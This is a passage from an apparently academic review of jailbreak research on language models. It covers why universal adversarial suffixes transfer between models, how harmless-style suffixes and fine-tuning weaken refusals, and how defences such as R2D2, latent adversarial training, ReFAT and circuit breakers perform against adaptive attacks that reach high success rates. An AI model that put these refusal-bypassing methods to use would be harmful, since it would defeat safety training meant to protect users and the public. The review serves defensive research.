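Triggers don't have to be gibberish to exploit such patterns. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) used a text-generating network to restrict the search to fairly fluent phrases. Human raters judged 44% of inputs from this attack to be natural, compared with 23% for Wallace and colleagues' method and 83% for real text. The phrases were slightly less effective, but they transferred between two architectures, an LSTM and BERT, and between two collections of film reviews, SST and IMDB.

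| Source | Target | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM on SST | BERT on SST | 13.91 | 51.19 |
| BERT on SST | LSTM on SST | 41.26 | 25.33 |
| LSTM on SST | LSTM on IMDB | 28.85 | 18.13 |
| LSTM on IMDB | LSTM on SST | 33.67 | 30.05 |

Transfer between the collections fits the idea that models learn the same word patterns from similar data. The classifiers are small by present standards, and each learned one narrow task.

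An attack on a model that makes decisions about documents shows a similar mixture of word associations and structure. In *FlipJev* (2026), universal suffixes flipped the model's answer to negative on 114 of 264 new documents, while a neutral note flipped none. Eight of the nine suffixes contained a word for the negative answer. But no altered version of the suffixes flipped more than 4% of the answers, so the effect depended on particular words in a particular order.

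### Suffixes as features

Chat models learn from far more varied text, and no one has a list of artefacts that would predict a jailbreak. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) instead tested whether a suffix that sets a harmless answer style can also weaken refusals. Using only harmless examples, they searched for one suffix that made models answer as a poem and another that made them answer point by point. On Llama2-7B, each suffix controlled the style of harmless answers about 87% of the time. When added to harmful requests, the point-by-point suffix got past refusals 67.8% of the time, and the poem suffix never did. On Mistral-7B, which has weaker safety training, the point-by-point suffix succeeded 88.3% of the time and the poem suffix 66.8%.

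Zhao, Li and colleagues also used harmful examples to search for suffixes, then added those suffixes to harmless prompts. Some suffixes produced a consistent style, including one that gave bulleted answers. The researchers suspect that the search exploits this style because many harmful requests call for step-by-step instructions. They acknowledge that other suffixes produced no style they could recognise.

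Further training had a similar effect. After training on 1,000 harmless point-by-point answers, Llama2 complied with 80.4% of harmful requests, compared with 20.2% after training on random harmless answers and 14.2% after training on poems. Learning a style from harmless data can evidently make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

These are robust features in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, because people can recognize a bulleted list. The experiments also don't establish why that style works. A point-by-point answer may begin with the kind of agreeable opening that GCG optimizes for. If so, the suffix would work by producing those first few tokens, and the format would be incidental.

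*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) comes closer to the experiment with mislabelled images. It replaced the instructions in a small training set with strings that look garbled to people but are equivalent for a model. Three models trained on the garbled version won 49.78%, 47.13% and 52.22% of comparisons with the same models trained on the original, so they were about equally good. This may mean that the garbled strings carry usable information, but the answers in the training set were ordinary text, and a model can learn a lot about answering well from those alone. Separating the two effects requires a comparison with models trained on the same answers and random instructions. The paper also found that models filter out irrelevant tokens and infer the meaning from the relevant ones, which suggests that recognisable words in the strings supply some of the meaning.

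Sentence structure can act as an artefact too. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models rely on accidental links between syntax and subject area in their training data, and that exploiting these links can bypass refusals. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o and Llama-4, because the researchers couldn't confirm that these models had been trained on the instruction data in question.

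If suffixes exploit shared patterns, those from different source models should activate some of the same features. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the most active autoencoder features using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features two sets share by the number in either. The index averaged 0.36 between suffixes from different source models and 0.09 between suffixes and random text. Two sets of 100 features would share about 53 features at 0.36 and 17 at 0.09. The overlap between suffixes is substantial, but it may arise because they were all optimised for similar goals, and it doesn't show that the features were predictive in the training data.

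### Patterns in the data or overlaps in storage

In the data-based account, a perturbation works by altering a pattern that really predicts the target class, so a network with a separate dimension for every feature will still be vulnerable. In the storage-based account, the vulnerability comes from interference, which enough dimensions should eliminate.

The mislabelled images are evidence that interference doesn't fully explain adversarial perturbations. If the perturbations were pure interference, a network trained on them would learn to associate unrelated features with the target class, which would not help it classify clean images. Because training on them does help, ordinary perturbations must carry some real information about the class. Nakkiran's perturbations fool one network but are useless for training others, as one would expect from interference peculiar to a single network,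 although overfitting could also produce them.

The experiment with robust training images is harder to interpret. The network became less vulnerable without a change in architecture, which seems to favour the data-based account. But those images also contain fewer features worth learning, so the network may have stored fewer per dimension. Stevinson and colleagues varied the number of dimensions directly but did not remove non-robust patterns from their image data.

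To separate the two causes, researchers could train narrow and wide networks on either ordinary images or images stripped of non-robust features, and estimate how many features each network stores per dimension. If the data is the main cause, wide networks trained on ordinary images should remain vulnerable, and narrow ones trained on the stripped images should become robust even when their features still overlap. If storage is the main cause, width should matter more than the choice of images. Researchers could run a version of this test in text by rebalancing the sentence pairs in SNLI until no single word predicted the label. Any one-word triggers that still worked on narrow models but not on wide ones would point to interference.

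Both causes can operate in the same network, and Stevinson and colleagues present their account as a complement to data-based explanations. The data determines which patterns are worth learning, and the network's capacity determines how much their directions must overlap. Two models trained on similar text could be vulnerable to the same attack because they learned the same brittle pattern, arranged their features in the same way, or both.

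## Similar representations in different models

A suffix might transfer because two models represent inputs in similar ways, so that the same tokens have similar effects in both. This is hard to test directly because layers in different models can have different numbers of dimensions, and their coordinates don't correspond. Researchers instead compare which inputs have similar representations within each model.

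### The convergence hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are coming to represent inputs in similar ways, even when they differ in architecture, training data and purpose. It suggests that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of the world. Its main explanation is that few representations work well for many tasks at once, so training a model on more tasks leaves fewer suitable representations. It adds that larger models should be better at finding a good representation, and that training tends to favour simple ones.

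Huh and colleagues measured similarity with a mutual nearest-neighbour score. A researcher gives both models the same inputs and, for each input, lists the $k$ others whose activations are closest to it in each model. Suppose $k$ is 3, and the nearest neighbours of some prompt are $\{1,2,3\}$ in one model and $\{2,3,4\}$ in the other. The lists share two prompts, and Huh and colleagues divide this by $k$ to get 2/3. Other versions divide by the number of distinct prompts in the two lists, which gives 2/4. If an input scores $m$ by the first method, it scores $m/(2-m)$ by the second, so scores from papers that use different versions aren't directly comparable.

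Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. They also compared image models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models agreed more with the image models, but the score, which measures how much two models' lists of 10 nearest neighbours overlap, reached only 0.16. Two random lists from the 1,023 candidates would overlap by about 0.01, so 0.16 is well above chance, although most of the neighbours still differed. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

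Some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making a network deeper or wider can by itself raise its similarity scores. After they corrected for this, the convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. Different models still placed the same inputs near each other, but at different distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also corrected its scores, but found that the similarity in how models relate inputs to each other extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

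The link between a language model's performance and its agreement with image models also weakened when *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the test set from about a thousand image–caption pairs to a million. A larger set probably makes the test stricter. Two models may both place a picture of a dog closer to other dogs than to cars, but differ in which of a thousand dogs they place closest.

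### Predicting which jailbreaks work on another model

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) applied the neighbour score to jailbreaks. They studied 20 open chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, giving 380 ordered source-target pairs. Their 10,329 prompts came from applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. They sampled ten answers to each prompt from every model, about two million in all, and scored them from 0 to 1 with the StrongREJECT judge.

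The average of the ten scores is the prompt's strength on that model, and the highest is its success. A prompt that produces one fully harmful answer and nine refusals has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. Repeated sampling mattered because the scores for nearly one prompt in five ranged from 0 to 1.

Angell and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless prompts across models. They used harmless prompts so that refusals would not affect the score. They took the activations about four-fifths of the way through each model because similarity at that depth predicted transfer best. This choice may make the relationship between similarity and transfer look somewhat stronger than it is.

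Their measure of transfer is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Let $p$ be a random prompt that succeeded on the target, $q$ a random prompt that failed there, and $\mu$ a prompt's strength on the source. Then, ignoring ties,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\big(\mu(p) > \mu(q)\big).$$

Suppose two prompts with source strengths of 0.9 and 0.4 succeed on the target, and two with strengths of 0.6 and 0.1 fail. The successful prompt was stronger on the source in three of the four pairings of a success with a failure, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 means that strength on the source does not help predict success on the target.

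The AUROC therefore measures how well results on one model predict results on another, not how often jailbreaks transfer. If only ten of the 10,329 prompts succeeded on the target, but those were the ten strongest on the source, the AUROC would be 1. If 9,000 succeeded, but strength on the source was unrelated to success on the target, it would be 0.5.

Pairs of highly similar models never had a low AUROC. Among less similar pairs, the AUROC varied widely and was sometimes as high as for the similar pairs. Similar representations may therefore be enough to make success predictable, but they aren't necessary, perhaps because some jailbreaks are strong on almost any model.

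Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the AUROC rose more steadily with similarity. But only six of the 20 models are that large, which leaves 15 distinct pairs, four of them within a single family.

The 33 strategies were mostly techniques such as role-play, persuasion, ciphers and instructions about format, but they also included two sets of ready-made suffixes optimised with GCG. In this part of the study, the researchers used the "source" model only to measure a prompt's strength, not to search for the prompt. A GCG search can exploit peculiarities of its source model, as the overfitting in Zou and colleagues' experiments suggests. The results are therefore better evidence that similar models have similar weaknesses than that a newly found suffix will transfer between them.

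The ICLR 2026 version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that prompts asking the model to adopt a persona transferred far more often than ciphers. Angell and colleagues interpret this to mean that natural-language prompts exploit representations the models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of each model. Differences in ability could produce the same result, since a small model that can't decode a cipher won't give a harmful answer to it. Testing each model on harmless messages in the same ciphers would show how much of the difference comes from decoding ability.

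### Making two models more alike

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues used distillation, training models to imitate others from a different family. The imitating models learned only from the target models' answers to harmless requests. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model imitated Gemma 2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means they shared about 59 of every 100 neighbours, up from about 44. Similarity in the other two pairs rose by 0.10 to 0.12. These changes are substantial, since scores above 0.5 had been rare in the earlier comparison.

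Transfer improved in all three pairs. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model after training scored higher on the target, on average, than those that were strong on the same model before training. Neither the target nor the jailbreaks had changed, so the training must have changed which jailbreaks were strong on the imitating model and made that model a better guide to the target's weaknesses.

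Angell and colleagues also searched for new suffixes on each source model before and after it was trained to imitate the target. The suffixes found after this training transferred better in every pair. This result is more relevant to the transfer of GCG suffixes because here the search was run on the source model and produced different strings.

These experiments show that imitation improves transfer, but imitation changes other things besides similarity. A model that copies another's answers may also copy their phrasing and opening words, which could itself help GCG suffixes transfer. Similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, while transfer followed a different pattern. Angell and colleagues note that they measured similarity at a single layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model.

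Training a model to imitate a larger one from the same family had almost no effect on similarity. This makes it a useful control, because if transfer also improved in this case, greater similarity could not be the reason. Training on answers from an unrelated third model would test whether any additional training improves transfer.

### Images that fail to transfer

Vision-language models accept both images and text. In the most common design, a vision network turns the image into vectors, a small connecting network converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model processes them together with the text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised images to make such models answer harmful requests, studying more than 40 open models.

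Every adversarial image worked on the model it was made for, across many different requests, but almost none worked on another model. Transfer did not improve when the two models shared a vision network or a language model, or when their safety training matched. Images optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight, but not on any model outside the group.

Schaeffer and colleagues found some transfer when the models were nearly identical. They tested four models with the same components and starting weights, three of which had trained on additional data. An image made for the first model raised the others' scores for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first model. Further training weakened transfer. An image made for a model after one pass through its training data raised the same model's score after three passes only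 from about 30% to 40%. When the models started from the same weights but trained in a different number of stages, the images did not transfer.

At first sight, these failures seem to conflict with the results for text. The images didn't transfer between models that contain the same language model, even though such models should have similar representations.

### The same neighbours in different coordinates

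Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain the difference by distinguishing attacks on a model's input from attacks on its activations. Consider a network that computes activations $\phi(x)$ and multiplies them by weights $w$ to get its output, $w\cdot\phi(x)$. A second network rotates the activations and compensates in the weights:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top}w.$$

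Any attack on the input that works on one of these rotated copies also works on the other. But if an attacker adds the same $\delta$ to the activations of both, the first network's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$.

For example, let $w$ and $\delta$ both be $(1,0)$. The perturbation raises the first network's output by 1. If $Q$ is a quarter turn, then $Q\delta$ is $(0,1)$, and the second network's output doesn't change. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the effect on the second network is as likely to be in the wrong direction as in the right one. It is typically about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times the size of the effect on the first, or roughly 1% for 4,096 dimensions.

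Rotation preserves all distances, so the two networks have exactly the same nearest neighbours and a mutual nearest-neighbour score of 1. An attack on one network's activations can therefore fail completely on the other, even when the score is perfect.

Even the theory behind the convergence hypothesis leaves the orientation of the coordinates open. Huh and colleagues analysed an idealised kind of training in which a model learns which observations tend to occur together. With enough data, the inner product of two activations approaches the pointwise mutual information of the observations, plus a constant:

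$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \mathrm{PMI}(a,b) + c.$$

Applying the same rotation to every activation doesn't change these inner products, so two models that had converged completely in this sense could still represent the same input with very different lists of numbers.

Some pairs of independently developed language models arrange inputs very similarly, but in almost unrelated coordinates. Gupta and colleagues compared such models with the same number of dimensions and found that the average cosine similarity between their activations for the same text was below 0.05. They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the inner products between all pairs of inputs and is therefore unaffected by rotation. The CKA scores ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99, out of a maximum of 1.

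Gupta and colleagues attacked these models' activations by optimising soft prompts, which are embeddings that need not correspond to any text and are placed before a request. Soft prompts that worked on one model mostly failed on the others. They then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved 13 versions, whose activations had cosine similarities above 0.9 and CKA scores above 0.99. Soft prompts consistently transferred between these versions. The results for individual soft prompts varied a lot between runs, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

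Each model computes its own activations from the tokens, so the same text suffix can push activations away from refusal in two models even if the numbers that make up their refusal directions are unrelated. Ball and colleagues calculated a separate refusal direction for every model.

Gupta and colleagues argue that images behave more like attacks on activations, because each model's connecting network converts them differently. When they optimised perturbations after the connecting network, where the image enters the language model, the perturbations transferred. This suggests the connecting network was the main obstacle to transfer in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments. Text suffixes also transferred between these vision-language models, though a single suffix's success rate on new models ranged from 0% to 100%.

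The distinction doesn't fully explain why attacks on inputs transfer. In the mathematical example, input attacks must transfer because the networks give identical outputs for every input. Real models give similar outputs on ordinary text, but their outputs could still differ on gibberish. Input attacks rarely transferred between Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks with independent features, although the networks had learned the same task.

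Transfer depends on whether models also agree on unusual inputs. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues found that the boundaries at which different classifiers change their answers lie close together in arbitrary directions. This helps explain why many attacks transfer, but the researchers also constructed cases where transfer fails. For chat models, a neighbour score based on harmless prompts can't show whether the models agree on unusual inputs, because, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes, such scores depend on the data as well as on the models. Repeating the comparison with suffixes attached to the prompts would test whether the agreement extends to the inputs that attackers use.

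### Tokenisers, families and safety training

Similar models often have other things in common that could explain transfer, such as a tokeniser. Different model families often split the same string into different tokens, although *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, an updated account of Gupta and colleagues' work, describes text as entering models through a shared tokeniser. According to *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026), 60% of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens are also in Qwen's vocabulary, and 54% are in the vocabulary used by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A suffix of 20 tokens in one model may therefore become a longer sequence of shorter tokens in another.

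Si and colleagues found that suffixes optimised on Qwen affected QwQ more than suffixes optimised on Llama did, and attributed this to the tokeniser that QwQ shares with Qwen. But QwQ also belongs to the Qwen family, so similar training could be the reason instead. Other results show that a shared tokeniser is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. Suffixes optimised on Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5, which has a different tokeniser, but not on Llama2-7B-Chat, which has the same one.

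Models in the same family usually share a tokeniser, much of their architecture and some of their training data. Of the 190 distinct pairs that Angell and colleagues compared, 57 are within a family. If most of the highly similar pairs are within a family, any of these shared properties could explain their high AUROC. In the vision-language experiments, text suffixes also seemed to transfer better between models built on the same language model, and any of these properties could explain that too.

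The distillation experiment paired models from different families, and the training changed neither the tokeniser nor the architecture of the imitating model, so these can't explain the improvement in transfer. They may still limit how well suffixes transfer in other cases.

Safety training affects how often an attack works on the target, however similar the two models are. A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than the reverse. Angell and colleagues averaged the AUROC over both directions, which hides any asymmetry between them.

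GCG succeeded far more easily on Meade and colleagues' copy of Llama2-7B-Chat than on the original, even though both had the same tokeniser, architecture and base model, which shows how much safety training can matter. Similarity may help predict which jailbreaks will work best on a target, while the target's safety training largely determines how many work at all. Measuring the similarity between the copy and the original would test this directly. A high score would show that two models can represent harmless prompts alike and still differ greatly in how well they resist suffixes.

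## Changing activations to make models resistant

If suffixes work by moving a model's activations, developers could train the model to respond safely even when its activations move. Several defences published since 2024 take this approach. They rely to different degrees on findings about refusal, so comparing them with a baseline that ignores those findings can show whether the findings help.

### Training on attacks

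Adversarial training is that baseline, because it requires no theory of a model's internals. The developer attacks the model, trains it to respond well to the attacked prompts, and repeats the process. Let $a_\theta(x)$ be the altered prompt that an attack finds for a harmful request $x$, and let $y$ be a refusal. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid a_\theta(x_i)\big).$$

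The altered prompt depends on the model's parameters $\theta$, so the developer has to keep updating the attacks as the model changes. This takes a few gradient steps for images, but for text, a GCG search has to run the model on thousands of candidate suffixes.

R2D2 trains a model against a pool of GCG attacks and keeps improving the attacks during training. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) counted 2,566 forward and 6 backward passes for R2D2, compared with one of each for ordinary fine-tuning.

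R2D2 works best against the attack it trains on. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested a version of Mistral 7B trained with R2D2. GCG, the attack used in training, succeeded on 7.8% of harmful requests, but PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request until the target complies, succeeded on 59.9%. The R2D2 model also scored 6.00 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, while the ordinary Mistral chat model scored 7.60. Adversarial training may not account for the whole gap, because the two models had also gone through different chat training. When Yu and colleagues applied R2D2 to a Mistral chat model, its MT-Bench score hardly changed, from 7.02 to 6.97, but it answered fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous, 80.0% instead of 92.4%.

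Training on a fixed collection of attacks takes less compute than searching for new ones during training, but seems to give much weaker protection. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested two defences of this kind, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which train models to ignore prompt injections, instructions that an attacker plants in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. A standard set of injections reportedly succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. An adaptive attack, one designed with the defence in mind, succeeded 96% of the time, and another succeeded against StruQ in every case. Nasr and colleagues draw a parallel with image classifiers, where only training that searches for new attacks as it goes has produced meaningful robustness. R2D2 trains this way, but they did not test it.

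### Attacking hidden activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) avoids the search over text by perturbing activations inside the model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into a first part $f_\theta$, which turns a prompt into activations, and a second part $g_\theta$, which turns those activations into predictions. For each harmful request $x$ they had a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y$. An attacker first looks for the perturbation, up to a certain length, that makes the harmful answer most likely:

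$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\ \tilde y\big).$$

Training then adjusts the model to refuse in spite of that perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^{*}),\ y\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model gives the stated answer a high probability. As with input embeddings, gradient descent can find $\delta^{*}$ in a few steps. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed only the prompt tokens' activations, at four layers spread through the network.

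The approach is based on the idea that safety training suppresses harmful abilities without removing them. If different jailbreaks reach the same abilities through similar internal states, training against those states should protect the model from jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. However, some perturbations may produce states that no text can, which would waste some of the training.

Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with refusal training and with a similar method that perturbs the input embeddings. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B, in percent. The first three columns are attack success rates, and the last gives the number of passes through the model relative to refusal training.

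| Model | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling | MMLU accuracy | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.7 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 63.8 | – |
| Refusal training | 3.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 63.9 | 1 |
| Refusal training, embedding and latent perturbations | 0.9 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 61.3 | 9 |

Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement against GCG and prefilling, though it made PAIR more successful. Adding the perturbations lowered the success rates of all three attacks further, but also lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. The true success rates may be lower than those in the table. The researchers checked some responses by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the responses the automated judge had marked as successful attacks were not.

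On Llama 2 7B, the combined method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 and did at least as well on all but one measure. It used only about 36 times fewer GPU hours, because the GCG attack in R2D2 can test many candidate suffixes in parallel.

LAT makes little use of interpretability. Its designers had to believe that activations were a good place to attack, but a gradient search chooses the perturbation, so nobody needs to know which features it changes. It does help to know what the unwanted behaviour looks like. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one model against an attacker that aimed for particular harmful answers and another against an attacker that only steered the model away from refusing. The second model resisted some attacks about as well as the first but did much worse against others.

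### Training without the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues used a finding about refusal instead of searching for a perturbation. They first compared activations for harmful requests with and without four kinds of jailbreak, including GCG and PAIR, in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. On average, all four moved activations against the refusal direction, much more than expected by chance.

They then left the jailbreak in the prompt but reset the component along the refusal direction to its average for the plain harmful requests, and the attacks mostly stopped working. This is close to the direct test missing from Ball and colleagues' study of suffix push, and it supports the idea that a jailbreak has to lower this component to succeed. But jailbreaks may also have other effects that help them work. Arditi and colleagues found that adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse even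 harmless requests, so restoring the component might block a jailbreak even if it also worked in some other way.

The resulting method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), teaches the model to refuse harmful requests while the refusal direction is missing. Let $H(x)$ be the activations for a prompt and $R$ the refusal direction at each layer. For a harmful request $x$ with refusal $y$, the loss is

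$$-\,p\,\log P_\theta\big(y \mid H(x)-R\big)\;-\;(1-p)\,\log P_\theta\big(y \mid H(x)\big).$$

With probability $p$, the model has to refuse without its usual signal, so it must learn to recognise harmful requests by other means. A second loss term trains it to answer harmless requests normally. The refusal direction changes as the model learns, so Yu and colleagues recalculated it every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. This needs about 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning, but no extra backward passes.

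The table shows some of the attack success rates, in percent, from a comparison of ReFAT with several alternatives. "Direction removed" means the attacker deletes the refusal direction from the model's activations. The last column gives the number of forward and backward passes relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

| Training | Llama 3: GCG | Llama 3: PAIR | Llama 3: direction removed | Mistral: GCG | Mistral: PAIR | Mistral: direction removed | Passes |
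|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 85.6 | – |
| Refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 70.0 | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 43.9 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 44.6 | 2,566 / 6 |
| Embedding perturbations | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 | 19.9 | 45.7 | 67.2 | 11 / 11 |
| LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 | – | – | – | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 21.1 | 1.5 / 1 |

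Training on embedding perturbations did about as well as ReFAT against GCG, even though it uses no knowledge of refusal. ReFAT did better against PAIR on both models, and also on Gemma. ReFAT's large advantage when the refusal direction is removed was expected, because it was trained on that removal. LAT is harder to compare because Yu and colleagues tested a model that Sheshadri's group had already trained on different data.

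Training on embedding perturbations also protected models better than R2D2 did against GCG, the attack R2D2 trains on, and took about 1% as many passes through the model. Ebrahimi and colleagues had found the opposite in their news classifier, where training on real character swaps worked better than training on perturbed embeddings. This may be partly because finding swaps took little compute in the small classifier, whereas GCG takes so much that R2D2 can train on relatively few attacks.

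ReFAT is the best evidence that an interpretability finding can help make models resistant, mainly by reducing computation. Because it uses a refusal direction known in advance, it avoids the search that other methods repeat throughout training. Yu and colleagues report that it needs 1,700 times less computation than R2D2, although their counts of forward and backward passes add up to a reduction of about 1,000-fold. Plain refusal training took nearly the same amount of computation as ReFAT but did far worse.

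However, the refusal training that Yu and colleagues compared with ReFAT may have been easy to beat. It barely affected GCG's success rate on Llama 3, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues' version cut GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the model away from harmful answers, while Yu and colleagues only trained it towards refusals. The two teams also used different data and judges, but a fair test of ReFAT would include Sheshadri and colleagues' version.

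A fuller experiment would also include a model trained with some other direction removed, to show that the choice of direction matters. Yu and colleagues compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions at making harmful answers more likely. It ranked near the top in the last few layers, so they concluded that it approximates the worst possible perturbation. But Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions per layer, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, with the worst perturbation, and the best of 99 would reach only about 0.04. If small perturbations have roughly linear effects, a direction with a similarity of 0.05 would usually rank above all 99 random directions, even though it is almost perpendicular to the worst perturbation.

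Some GCG suffixes still worked after ReFAT. Several made the model answer in another language or in an informal style, unlike the instructions Yu and colleagues had used to calculate the refusal direction. Yu and colleagues suggest calculating it from more varied text. ReFAT may also have another weakness, since it removes only one refusal direction at a time and Wollschläger and colleagues found others.

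### Rerouting harmful activations

Circuit breakers act on the states a model passes through while it writes a harmful answer, whatever prompt brought it there. Zou and colleagues, whose lead author also led the work on GCG, train a copy of the model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original's. For harmful text $x_s$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\cos\big(h_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\,h_{\text{new}}(x_s)\big)\Big),$$

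where $h_{\text{orig}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are the activations of the original and the new model. If the original activation is $(1,0)$ and the new one is $(0.6,0.8)$, the loss is 0.6. Once the new one reaches $(0,1)$, the loss is zero, and the ReLU removes any reason to go further. For harmless text $x_r$, a second loss keeps the activations where they were:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \big\lVert h_{\text{orig}}(x_r)-h_{\text{new}}(x_r)\big\rVert_2.$$

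A model that always refuses never enters the states that this training is meant to change. Zou and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the model harmful answers without the requests. They applied the loss for harmful text to the activations at two layers. For Llama 3, they also added examples of refusals to the harmless text so that the model would still be able to refuse.

In the original results, circuit breakers cut the average success rate on Llama 3 8B from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten tests, nine with attacks and one with plain requests. GCG's success rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5% and prefilling's from 84.9% to 3.3%, while the MT-Bench score barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00. On Mistral, the average success rate was 9.8% with circuit breakers and 31.7% with R2D2. However, GCG succeeded less often against R2D2 (7.8%) than against circuit breakers (11.2%).

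Zou and colleagues describe the method as independent of the attack, since it needs no examples of jailbreaks. However, its protection depends on the kinds of harm covered in training. They trained separate models on six categories of harmful text, and each model was most robust on categories close to its own. For example, training on cybercrime generalised less well than training on the broader category of illegal activities.

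The method assumes that harmful output has recognisable internal states, but nobody has to find a refusal direction or label a feature. Exactly where the activations end up isn't critical either, since a variant that pushed them towards random vectors that kept changing also worked. Probes that were trained on the same data and only monitored the activations came fairly close to the method's performance against attacks that weren't designed to evade the probes.

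Training on outputs may have some of the same effect. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples also stopped nearly all prefilling attacks, though they helped much less against GCG. Training separate copies of one model with each method, on the same harmful answers, would show whether changing activations adds anything.

### Attackers who adapt

Zou and colleagues had reported that an attack that optimises input embeddings succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama 3 and 15.7% on Mistral. Within weeks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) made the first challenge to these results, reaching 100% with a few simple changes to this kind of attack. Embeddings need not correspond to any text, so this result did not show whether someone typing a prompt could do the same. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues used an attack that writes ordinary text and succeeded on 100% of the requests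 they tested from HarmBench, the benchmark used in the original evaluation.

A low success rate against fixed prompts says little about an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose that each new attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. After 500 attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is

$$1-0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%.$$

An adaptive attacker does better by learning from failures. Nasr and colleagues describe a general loop in which the attacker proposes prompts, scores the results and uses the scores to choose the next prompts. They ran it with gradient methods, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search, and held a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each of 12 defences, they chose the method they thought most likely to succeed. Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most defences, although the rates originally reported for most of the 12 were near zero.

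They still consider gradient attacks on text, such as GCG, unreliable. A standard gradient attack is a fairly demanding test for image classifiers, but a language model can withstand GCG and still be easy to jailbreak by other means. In one subset of their tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in 100%.

Circuit breakers were the only defence among the 12 that works by changing a model's activations. Their failure doesn't show that LAT or ReFAT would fail in the same way, but the published tests of both mostly use standard attacks. Yu and colleagues ran their standard attacks with default settings. Their attack that removes the refusal direction is partly adaptive, since it targets the mechanism the defence is based on, but the model was trained against exactly this attack. A harder test would be to search for prompts that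 suppress refusal without changing the activations along that direction.

A defence may still be useful even if attacks on it succeed 100% of the time. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power and deliberately did not study how hard each defence was to break. Circuit breakers may still make jailbreaks take more time or computing power to find, which could deter casual attackers. Comparing the number of attempts needed with and without the defence would show how much harder it makes the attack.

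### Steering towards refusal with an autoencoder

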